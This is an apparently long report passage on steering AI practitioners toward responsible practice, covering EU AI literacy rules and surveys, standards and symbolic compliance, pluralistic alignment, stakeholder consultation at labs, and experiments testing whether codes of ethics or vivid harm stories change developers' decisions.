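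*AI literacy*, a guidance page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that companies don't need an AI officer, a standard course or an outside certificate. It recommends that they record what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, so they can prove at any time that they complied.

Two Bitkom surveys offer evidence on whether the duty produced more training. Each covered about 600 German companies with at least 20 employees. *Jedes zweite Unternehmen ermöglicht KI-Fortbildungen* (2024) reports the first, from the summer of 2024. The second took place in the summer of 2025, about five months after the duty began.

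| AI training offered | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| To all staff | 5% | 8% |
| To most staff | 16% | 21% |
| To selected staff | 28% | 25% |
| To nobody | 48% | 43% |

The share of companies training all or most of their staff rose from 21% to 29%, which is probably too large a change to be due to chance. The share training any staff rose from 49% to 54%, which could be due to chance. But the share of companies using AI rose from 20% to 36% over the same year, and a company that has just bought AI tools has good reason to train its staff whatever the law requires. The duty therefore explains at most part of a modest increase. Because it began on the same day across the EU, a fair test would need to compare companies there with similar ones elsewhere, such as in Switzerland.

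Many companies didn't know the law applied to them. In the 2025 survey, 215 companies used AI, so nearly all of them had a duty under Article 4, but only 138 companies said the AI Act affected them. Even if all 138 were AI users, at least 77 of the 215 (36%) didn't realise the Act covered them or weren't sure. Those who did know may have misread it, since 70% of the 138 expected to have at least one high-risk system, although companies mostly used AI for customer contact and marketing, which are rarely high-risk.

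Workers and employers gave similar answers. In Bitkom's spring 2025 survey, *Ein Fünftel wurde im Job zu KI geschult*, 20% of working people said their employer had trained them in AI, and 70% said their employer offered no such training.

Other figures look better. Statistik Austria's *IKT-Einsatz in Unternehmen 2025* reports that 83% of Austrian companies using AI offer their staff AI training. However, 94% of those companies relied at least partly on self-study or colleagues, and only 37% brought in an outside trainer. *A view from Brussels* notes that many companies in the Commission's catalogue of literacy programmes report training well over 80% of their workforce. But those companies chose to describe their programmes, and many had started them before the literacy duty existed.

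None of these numbers measures what anyone learned. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, state that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. They argue that employers mostly teach people to get more out of AI tools, whereas the law is about understanding how the tools fail. A recruiter who has learned to write excellent prompts may still not notice that the system ranks women lower. Testing staff may not reveal this gap, because widely used AI literacy tests may not measure the judgement people need at work, according to *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025). The paper suggests using realistic scenarios instead.

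The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, doubts that mandatory training is the right tool. It compares training to urging drivers to buy a parking ticket, and says a barrier at the exit would be safer. For example, a company could block staff from pasting customer records into a public chatbot instead of explaining why they shouldn't. But barriers only stop mistakes that someone has foreseen, and a recruiter still has to recognise a bad ranking of candidates.

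### Standards and certificates

Standards can reach practitioners even when no law requires them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation. It divides risk management into four functions. For the recruitment system, "govern" would mean deciding who is responsible for it, "map" would mean identifying whom it could harm, "measure" would mean running the bias test, and "manage" would mean fixing the problem or stopping the launch. Under the framework, staff should receive risk training relevant to their duties, though Velasco and colleagues note that it doesn't mention AI literacy.

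ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company that adopts it writes an AI policy, assesses risks, records its staff's competence, audits itself and fixes the problems it finds. It can then pay an independent auditor to check that it follows these procedures and certify it. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not its products, so a certified company can still sell a biased recruitment tool.

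Companies that use NIST's framework are hard to count because they don't have to register or pass an audit. Surveys of company rules give a rough upper limit, since a company with no AI policy can't be following either document seriously. Statistik Austria found that 34% of companies using AI had guidelines for it, and Bitkom's 2025 survey found that 23% of all companies had rules for generative AI. Use of either document in Austria and Germany is probably well below those figures, though large technology companies may be far ahead of the average.

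Individuals can earn certificates too. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance to people who pass its exam. techUK's *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a report by a British trade association, found that employers have little guidance on which qualifications show real expertise. It compares the field to privacy work 20 years ago, when privacy professionals had no established career paths. According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), European standards experts have begun to look at what skills an AI ethicist should have.

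An exam can show that someone knows about guidance and perhaps how to apply it, but a professional licence can also help them refuse a dangerous instruction. A doctor who could lose her licence has a strong reason to refuse, and her employer knows that any other doctor would face the same penalty. Someone with an AI governance certificate has much less protection, because her employer can give the job to a person without one.

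### Customers' questions

Customers can impose requirements on companies that no regulator has reached. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a tool that summarises medical notes. Its purchasing department sends the supplier a questionnaire asking which model the tool uses, how often it leaves out an allergy, and who will tell the hospital when the model changes. If nobody has measured the allergy omissions, a sales manager who wants the contract will ask an engineer to do so. The supplier may in turn question the lab that trained the model. The law leaves a gap here. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* notes that nobody is responsible for promoting AI literacy among upstream suppliers.

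Customer pressure only works if buyers are prepared to switch suppliers. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 93% of companies said they preferred German AI suppliers, but 70% of those using generative AI used ChatGPT, and 0.3% used Aleph Alpha, a German supplier. A supplier's nationality differs from its safety record, but buyers may treat both as things they would like and won't pay for. A small hospital also has little power over a frontier lab with millions of customers.

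A supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can attach its certificate instead of answering 50 questions, which saves both sides time. But the hospital then learns only that the supplier has a procedure for testing its tool, not how often the tool leaves out an allergy.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar problem in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures, which showed good faith whether or not they changed who got hired. Personnel specialists and lawyers spread these measures from company to company as good practice. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed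 the law, so employers had in effect helped decide what the law meant. Edelman and colleagues later studied about a thousand federal rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges had become more willing to defer to such measures, often without asking whether they worked.

Edelman thought this was most likely when a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results, and has weak enforcement. A company can't tell exactly what a vague law requires, so its safest course is to show effort. A policy document or training record does this and costs much less than delaying a launch.

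The legal scholar Ari Waldman applied this theory to privacy. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that compliance staff and software vendors interpret vague duties such as "privacy by design", and that they often aim to protect the company from fines more than its users from harm. As a result, companies accumulate privacy offices, impact assessments and training logs. In earlier interviews, published as *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he found that the commitments of chief privacy officers often hadn't reached the engineers who designed the products. This directly challenges the claim that a requirement reaches every practitioner. The organisations that required fairness tests without assigning anyone able to run them fit the same pattern.

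The old version of Article 4 was vague, but it required a result, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new one requires only measures, and the regulator recommends keeping records to prove them. A company could show its staff a half-hour video, keep the attendance list and reasonably claim to have complied. But nobody had a sound way to measure literacy under the old version, so strict enforcement might have created a market for easy tests. For this reason, Velasco and colleagues oppose AI literacy certificates for now. techUK has a related worry that ethics work could be reduced to regulatory checklists.

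Measures adopted for show can still do some good. An equal-opportunity officer hired to impress a court may take the job seriously, which gives employees someone to go to. Edelman herself accepted that such offices could lead to real change.

Legislators can also write rules that are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. They can specify the result, such as a maximum gap between groups on a named test. They can require an outsider to test the product rather than read the company's documents, and require the company to publish the results so that customers can compare products. Penalties have to cost the company more than the delay it would avoid by cheating. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend laws that companies can realistically follow and that put "substantive accountability" ahead of procedure.

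Precise rules have their own weakness, since companies can design their systems just to pass the test. If a law required the test that swaps applicants' names, for example, a company could pass perfectly by deleting the names before the applications reached the model, without removing any other bias.

### Can rules keep up?

Critics of regulation also argue that AI changes faster than legislators can write laws. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 with a list of banned practices that didn't mention apps for making fake nude images of real people. The EU added a ban in July 2026, and it took effect on 2 December, after the apps had spread widely.

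Supporters can reply that the ban shows rules can be updated. The Act requires regular reviews, and the Commission can set common rules if it finds an industry code of practice inadequate. Although two years is slow for a software company, it is fairly quick for a law covering 27 countries.

However, updates can also weaken rules. The regulation that banned these apps also softened the literacy duty and delayed the rules for recruitment software by 16 months. The delay gave more time to companies that had waited, after others had already paid for compliance to meet the original deadline. If companies come to expect delays, they will have less reason to prepare early for the next law.

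Some practitioners may fall outside the rules altogether. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act still excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This could exempt much of frontier labs' work on unreleased models, although some newer laws require labs to publish frontier safety frameworks.

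Legislators who want a law to last tend to write it in broad terms, and Edelman blamed such wording for symbolic compliance. The EU tried to avoid this by putting the general duty in the Act and leaving the technical detail to standards, which experts can revise without a new law. Until those standards arrive, each company's lawyers decide how large a gap in results between men and women its recruitment software may produce.

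## Asking practitioners to build for many values and consult those affected

The applicants this software ranks have no say in how large that gap is allowed to be, and advocates of pluralism think they should. These advocates argue that people who build a product put some of their own values into it, often without noticing, and that better training or stricter procedures won't fix this if the same few people still make every choice. They want practitioners to build systems that represent disagreement and to share some decisions with the people those systems affect.

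### Why the builders' values aren't enough

Suppose a team is deciding how a chatbot should advise someone whose elderly father can no longer live alone. The answer could stress a child's duty to take him in or each person's right to an independent life. If everyone on the team grew up with the same view, they may not realise they have made a choice. Being more conscientious wouldn't help them notice, because the answer would still look like common sense to them.

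Sorensen and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' answers skewed towards the views of people who are male, white, American, liberal and wealthy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a "Silicon Valley default". The usual training method may contribute. Companies ask people to compare answers, then train the model to give those the raters prefer on average. If seven in ten raters like blunt medical advice and three in ten like it gentle, the model learns to be blunt with everyone.

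Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, before and after such training. On their measure of distance, 0 means that the model spreads its answers exactly as the population does. The distance between Google's Gemma model and the American public rose from 0.36 before training to 0.52 after. For comparison, the American and Japanese publics were 0.26 apart. Every model they tested moved further from all three publics, though sometimes only slightly. These models date from early 2024 or before, so current ones may behave differently.

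Practitioners' own priorities may also be a poor guide to the public's. A survey published in 2022 by Jakesch and colleagues compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans and a group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. According to Deng and colleagues, the public gave transparency, accountability and privacy a higher priority than practitioners did. Practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public and the crowdworkers leaned towards safety and privacy. A team guided by its own ethics might therefore have worked on fairness while its users worried about who could read their messages. Few of those surveyed had used anything like ChatGPT, and their priorities may have changed since.

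### One question, three products

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates Sorensen and colleagues' three forms of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A hypothetical engineer is building a chatbot for the city's residents. In an invented poll, 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

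| Form | What a resident who asks the question sees | What the engineer needs | How she tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All three positions, with the reasons for each | The positions residents hold, and a rule for which to leave out | Check that every position appears and that its supporters recognise it |
| Steerable | An answer from a viewpoint the resident picks, such as putting people with limited mobility first | A list of permitted viewpoints, and evidence of what people who hold them think | Ask those people whether the answer is faithful |
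| Distributional | One position, which varies from one conversation to the next | A good poll of the right population | Ask the question many times and compare the shares with the poll |

Overton pluralism suits this chatbot best. A distributional model would tell half the residents to support a broad expansion and a fifth to oppose any change, so two neighbours could ask the same question and get opposite advice. But a city planner who wanted to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey would need the distributional model, because a balanced essay wouldn't help her predict how residents would answer. A disabled residents' group drafting a letter to the council would want a steerable model.

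The engineer also has to choose how to build it. For Overton pluralism, she could instruct an existing model to list the main positions. A 2024 system called Modular Pluralism combines a general model with several smaller ones, each representing a community, and uses another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to cover the range of positions by itself. That would probably cost less to run, but it would be harder to trace a view back to the community that holds it.

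Whichever she chooses, she needs evidence of what people think. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can produce many different answers and still miss a view that real people hold. A model that changes its answer when told the user is 70 may be repeating a stereotype about old people.

Checking only the final answers can mislead her too. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the steerable form to organisations, each with its own policy for making decisions. In one of the domains tested, models were similarly accurate but differed greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's decision process. A chatbot might give the answers that the city's policy requires while basing them on traffic speed instead of disabled access, and nobody would notice until the two called for different answers.

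A model can also match the whole population while being badly wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with two groups of equal size. Suppose half of the residents own a car, and 20% of owners and 80% of the others favour a street closure. Support across the city is 50%. A model that gets the groups the wrong way round, with 80% of owners in favour and 20% of the others, also arrives at 50%, but it is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. The engineer therefore has to test each group separately, but a poll of 1,000 people may include only a handful of, say, young car owners who use a wheelchair.

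Wu and Bodhwani reviewed research up to October 2026 and found 29 papers that stated both a form of pluralism and the real population it should reflect. Overton pluralism is the easiest form to ask of a practitioner, but researchers have studied it the least. Only four of the papers dealt with it, and none of those four tested whether a model covered the views within a particular country or social group.

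### Whom companies consult, and about what

The engineer can use a poll to learn what residents think about a question she has already chosen. Advocates of consultation also want the people affected to help decide what she builds. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) examined how far companies do this. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and Amnesty International, to find out why these organisations recommend consultation. Twenty-six wanted it to give affected people more power over decisions, and 22 wanted it to help developers foresee risks.

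The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most of the survey questions were about one system the person had worked on, which makes it harder to answer with good intentions rather than actual practice. The most common reasons for consulting anyone were to understand people's needs (58%) or concerns (52%) and to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

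The practitioners mostly consulted people who could affect sales. Typical users had been involved by 58% of them, but the general public by only 4%. Since 28% said their system affected the public, at most about one in seven of that group had involved it. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it themselves, such as job applicants, but only 11% had involved such people, so at most about a third of that group had done so.

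Consultation also came late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and usability (41%), and eight of the ten interviewees said they mostly involved outsiders in the later stages. None had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it would affect. Managers or client companies nearly always set it. An applicant consulted at this stage could say that the upload button is hard to find, but it would be too late to argue that software shouldn't rank applicants at all. In their review, Deng and colleagues also found that companies have involved users more since 2023, but usually to find faults after the team has settled the main features.

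Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from consultation could conflict with their employer's commercial interests. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but said managers cared only about damage to the company's reputation. The same person felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 came from a paid online panel. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people already interested in it. So practitioners in general may consult even less. Commercial consultation still has some value, since a nurse who tests a prototype may spot a layout that would lead her to misread a dose. Patients, who never see the screen, benefit much less from it.

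### Public input at frontier labs

People in almost every country use a frontier lab's models, so the lab can't invite everyone affected to a workshop. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead asked samples of the public how their models should behave.

Anthropic trains its models with a "constitution", a set of principles that the model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. The participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote and shows which statements have support across the groups. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles and did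 about as well at language and maths.

This was a research model, and it didn't replace Anthropic's commercial one. Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. The participants could propose anything, but the researchers decided how to merge and word the proposals, and Anthropic decided which would affect a product.

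OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Spec. Each person looked at five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec.

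People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but a random ranking would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted agreement by pairs of answers, as seems likely. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec's wording. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

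OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a person and some by a model. In one case, the person recognised that participants would want the Spec to cover indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules that ranked higher in the Spec. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct any misunderstandings of their views.

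The study was also less pluralist than it looks, because it concentrated on preferences most participants shared. OpenAI recognised that no single default would satisfy everyone where participants disagreed, but it left those disagreements, where a pluralist would have started, for future research.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* presented the Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can "help shape". Seven months later, the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justified the change by arguing that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This argument is about what the technology needs and doesn't depend on a new survey of the public.

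In the revised Spec, OpenAI explains more fully how a model should infer a user's intentions from the conversation and the user's history, and asks models to follow relevant social norms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what both allow. In effect, this is steerable pluralism with limits. A user can ask for an answer from a Catholic or a libertarian viewpoint, but OpenAI decides which viewpoints are not allowed.

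The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new spec with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. This matters particularly for pluralism, because nearly all the questions on which people's values conflict are hard cases.

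### Do safety researchers study the people at risk?

The critics similarly complain that AI safety researchers rarely study people, even though they want to protect humanity. For evidence, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
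|---|---|---|
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use automated metrics, such as benchmark scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Mention harm that AI does to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

None of the safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro argue that the field has a narrow idea of whose well-being counts as humanity's, and therefore treats hypothetical catastrophes as safety problems but documented racial harm as mere bias.

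The counts support the charge better than they support this explanation of it. Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and put most research on social bias under ethics. As they acknowledge, this definition partly explains why so few safety papers are about race. The counts would look much the same if safety researchers thought racial harm was serious but left it to colleagues in ethics. More than a third of the safety papers also try to work out what happens inside a model, which usually doesn't require human participants. About nine in ten ethics papers don't study people either.

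The complaint is more convincing where safety measures do harm. Silva and Oduro cite papers showing that filters for abusive language, and some training meant to make models safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. The papers present these findings as ethics, so a safety engineer who reads only safety papers might never see them. She could test a filter on thousands of messages, find it 95% accurate, and release it without learning that it blocks ordinary greetings in the dialect, which a few speakers could have told her.

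Most frontier safety frameworks specify what a lab will do if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not what it will do if the model treats Black users worse than others. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks as exceptions that cover discrimination.

### Cost, unclear requirements and lack of power

Practitioners who like the idea of consultation still object that they lack the resources for it. Several studies in the review by Deng and colleagues describe failed attempts to involve outside experts, who were too expensive or weren't free before the deadline. Privacy rules can prevent a company from showing doctors its data, and companies struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because the law restricts what companies may record about race or health. Practitioners are also generally short of time for responsible-AI work.

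Some researchers have tried to avoid the cost by simulating the public. The PERSONA dataset, for example, contains 1,500 invented users with synthetic opinions. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating such characters as equivalent to a measured population. A team can use them to rehearse an interview, but can't rely on them to reveal a harm that no one has written about. Sharing real data is a better way to save money. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so a startup can study how people in several countries rank sensitive answers without running its own survey. Teams can also focus their effort on systems that could do serious harm, rather than on something like an app that sorts holiday photos.

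A product manager might object that "respect everyone's values" isn't a requirement, because nobody could say when a team had met it. Research on pluralism has helped turn this goal into requirements that an engineer can test, such as "Cover every position that at least 10% of residents hold, and have supporters of each confirm that the answer is fair."

People will still disagree about which answer is best, so the team has to combine their opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest recording each person's rating separately and then choosing an explicit rule. Suppose three residents give a rating out of ten to each of two answers to the question about car-free streets. The answer favouring broad expansion gets 9, 9 and 1, and the 1 comes from a wheelchair user who depends on her car. The answer favouring exemptions gets 6, 6 and 5. A setting called α determines how much weight low ratings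 receive. The engineer raises each rating to the power of 1 − α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power of 1/(1 − α). When α is 1, she uses the geometric mean instead.

| Value of α | What the rule amounts to | Broad expansion | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ordinary average | **6.3** | 5.7 |
| 1 | The geometric mean | 4.3 | **5.6** |
| Infinity | The lowest rating | 1 | **5** |

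The ordinary average favours the first answer, while both of the other rules favour the second. Current training methods also involve a choice like this, but the averaging hides it. With an explicit rule, the people affected can at least see the choice and argue about it. Someone still has to set α, though, and one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's. Many philosophers who believe in plural values also deny that anyone can trade them off on a single scale.

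The most serious objection is that companies consult people without giving them any power. The participants give up their time, the company gets credit for listening, and its managers decide as they would have anyway. Kallina and colleagues worry that calling every kind of consultation "stakeholder involvement" makes such ethics washing easier. In both labs' exercises, the company chose the method and could reject any result.

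OpenAI could reasonably defend keeping the final say. Its participants judged one conversation at a time, and a rule that seems harmless in a single conversation, such as letting the model write political messages for a particular audience, could allow someone to manipulate millions of people. A thousand survey respondents also have no mandate from everyone else. But a company can give up some power without letting a survey write its rules. It can take its final proposals back to the participants, which OpenAI didn't do, and publish what it rejected and why, which OpenAI did for some proposals. It can also hand over one well-defined decision, such as letting a panel of job applicants decide how large a gap between groups its recruitment software may show.

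Few companies are likely to do this unprompted, so Kallina and colleagues suggest a legal duty to report, at the start of a project, how affected communities helped choose its purpose. This would move consultation to the stage when it can change the most. But a company could easily comply just for show, with one poorly attended meeting and a list of who came, unless it also had to state what it changed as a result.

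## Experiments on whether messages and training change developers' decisions

A call, a course or a harm-finding tool, like a consultation, is worth little unless it changes something. People who favour persuasion or teaching assume that a practitioner who hears a good argument or learns a useful method will make different decisions at work. If that assumption is wrong, both approaches could raise awareness for years without affecting any products.

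Interviews can't show whether training changed a developer's decision. Suppose a data scientist takes a fairness course and later persuades her manager to postpone a launch because her model ranks women lower. She may credit the course, but she can't know what she would have done without it. Andročec could have a coding agent build the same application with and without security instructions, but researchers can't observe the same person making the same decision both with and without the course. The nearest substitute is to give the course to a random half of a group of practitioners and compare the two halves' decisions.

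Controlled experiments on practitioners are rare. Deng and colleagues found only two among the 161 papers they reviewed. The available tests differ in how close they come to a real decision. Some researchers asked people what they would do in an imaginary case, some counted the problems people noticed, and some only asked people to rate themselves.

### A code of ethics and 11 scenarios

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code affects what developers say they would do. The participants were 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience and 63 students from a third-year university software engineering course.

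Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, mostly drawn from dilemmas programmers had posted online, and for each either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer could copy company data onto a personal hard drive to work from home, or stay late at the office.

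The code had no detectable effect on the answers to any scenario, for students or professionals. The researchers also tracked whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have built software to evade a test. That was 21 of the 49 who saw the code of ethics (43%) and 21 of the 56 who didn't (38%).

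NC State, the researchers' university, titled its press release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, a stronger claim than these results support. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of more than about 25 percentage points in a given scenario. In the scenario about collecting users' data, for example, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose the second option, against 46% of those who didn't. That could be a real effect, but among 11 scenarios chance will often produce a gap of that size.

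The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder rather than with no message about ethics. The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas on which people in a pilot had disagreed, and a code of broad principles may not settle such cases.

Above all, reading a code once is a weak treatment. Nobody discussed it with the participants, showed them how it applied to a case or mentioned it again. The result is a good reason to doubt that asking new employees to read a code and tick a box changes much, but it is little evidence about a course with practice and feedback, or a code that managers enforce. Still, it is discouraging that the code didn't noticeably change even what participants said they would do, since people usually find it easier to say they will behave well than to do it.

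In the same experiment, 19 of the students said afterwards that they had recognised the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would have built the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students would have. The researchers didn't assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the professionals' answers can't confirm the pattern. Still, McNamara and colleagues suggested that developers might decide differently if they saw how their own choices resembled notorious cases.

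### Data scientists who ignored the templates

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI [responsible AI] Applies to My Model*, tested stories about the practitioner's own project. They set out to reach practitioners who don't champion responsible AI, because most earlier research on responsible-AI tools had involved people who already cared about it.

The researchers started in 2023 at a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI practices. They observed meetings and working sessions for about 22 hours and interviewed staff. The organisation's governance team had written templates, workflows and training modules, and coached data scientists in using them. This approach is close to what advocates of teaching on the job recommend.

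The data scientists mostly ignored it. One filled in a template for designing a system but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to. Another team completed them after the fact to show clients it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none.

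Nahar and colleagues suspect that these people had heard so much in the news about bias by race and gender that they dismissed responsible AI whenever a project didn't obviously involve either, and so overlooked risks to privacy or safety. This is plausible, but client deadlines also took priority in the meetings, as people who want to change organisations would expect. The researchers studied only one organisation and couldn't record what people said, so they can't separate the two explanations. Their observations do show that good materials and patient coaching can fail when people don't think responsible AI concerns them.

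### Stories about surprising harms

The researchers then built a tool that writes short, fictional accounts of harm caused by the user's own AI system. They called these "sticky stories", after *Made to Stick*, a book about why people remember some ideas and forget others. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps putting off maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift breaks down during the annual shareholder meeting and traps David, the only employee who uses it, for hours. The investigation that follows costs the company millions of dollars.

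A sticky story is meant to be surprising, concrete, severe and relevant to the project, and the stories together should cover varied people and harms. The user first describes the system to the tool. A language model lists the people the system could affect, including some that developers tend to forget, such as producers whose films a recommendation system rarely shows. It drafts a story for each combination of person and type of harm, and rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable. The tool picks the most unusual drafts, adds detail and shows the user the two most severe.

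For comparison, the researchers asked the same language model for stories about harm without these extra steps. They checked 240 stories, using a language model for most of the judging. Of the sticky stories, 78% counted as surprising, against 35% of the ordinary ones. Slightly fewer of the sticky stories were relevant (89% against 98%), because some were too dramatic to be believable.

To test the stories' effect on practitioners, the researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine-learning models, since a notice about responsible AI would have attracted people who already championed it. They analysed sessions with 29 people. Each person worked on two sections of a responsible-AI assessment for one of their own projects, thinking aloud while listing possible harms and ways to reduce them. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned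 each person either two sticky stories or two ordinary ones of similar length.

| Average per person | Ordinary-story group, first task | Ordinary-story group, second task | Sticky-story group, first task | Sticky-story group, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |

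On average, people with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as people with ordinary ones. (The paper's introduction gives ten times, which doesn't match the averages.) The sticky-story group also added more than four times as many new categories of harm per person. The averages imply totals of 22 new categories for the 16 people in that group and four for the 13 in the other.

In the recordings, people with ordinary stories tended to skim them, and one asked whether they could simply copy a story into the form. People with sticky stories were more likely to spend time questioning the story and comparing it with their own system. One participant, who worked on AI that writes code, began by saying of responsible AI, "I don't really believe in it, to be honest," and spent two minutes on the first task without listing any harms. After reading the sticky stories, this participant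 called one very implausible, but then accepted that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

### How much the story experiment shows

Everyone did the task without stories first, so the experiment can't show how much better stories are than no stories. People might have spent longer on the second task because they were used to the form, or less time because they were tired. Both groups did the tasks in the same order, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two kinds of story. The sticky-story group happened to spend less time on the first task, which left it more room to improve, but the difference between the groups remained large after the researchers adjusted for this.

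Time spent is a poor measure of careful thought, since people also slow down when a story confuses them. The number of new categories is a better measure, but the tool was designed to select unusual harms, so a participant who wrote down a harm from a sticky story would often get credit for a new category without having thought of anything. In a fairer test, participants would look for harms in an unfamiliar system after the stories were taken away.

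The participants were also friendlier to responsible AI than the data scientists at the partner organisation. Only two of the 29 openly dismissed it, and both got sticky stories, so we can't tell how such people would have reacted to ordinary ones. The researchers described nine others as new to the subject but willing to learn, and five were champions. The champions did about equally well with either kind of story, as you would expect if sticky stories mainly supply motivation, but five people are too few to confirm this.

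Choosing the most severe stories could misdirect a team's limited time. A vivid story about a trapped employee might lead the team to work on an unlikely disaster and ignore a common, duller problem, such as a form that times out for slow typists. The researchers wanted to provoke thought, not to produce a complete list of risks, so a team that used these stories would still need to estimate how likely each harm was.

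Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had done anything as a result of the session. Only nine replied. All six respondents from the sticky-story group described changes at work, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, adding safety checks to training data, or rewriting a product's terms and conditions. Of the three respondents from the ordinary-story group, one had changed nothing, one had a vague intention to use AI more responsibly, and one had made plans and told their employer's responsible-AI team about the study.

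These replies are the closest the study comes to evidence about decisions. But people who had done something were probably more likely to answer, and nobody checked their accounts. A good team might also have made several of the changes anyway, such as stricter rules for labelling data. Nahar and colleagues reported the replies for completeness and drew no statistical conclusion from them.

### Datasheets and noticing a problem

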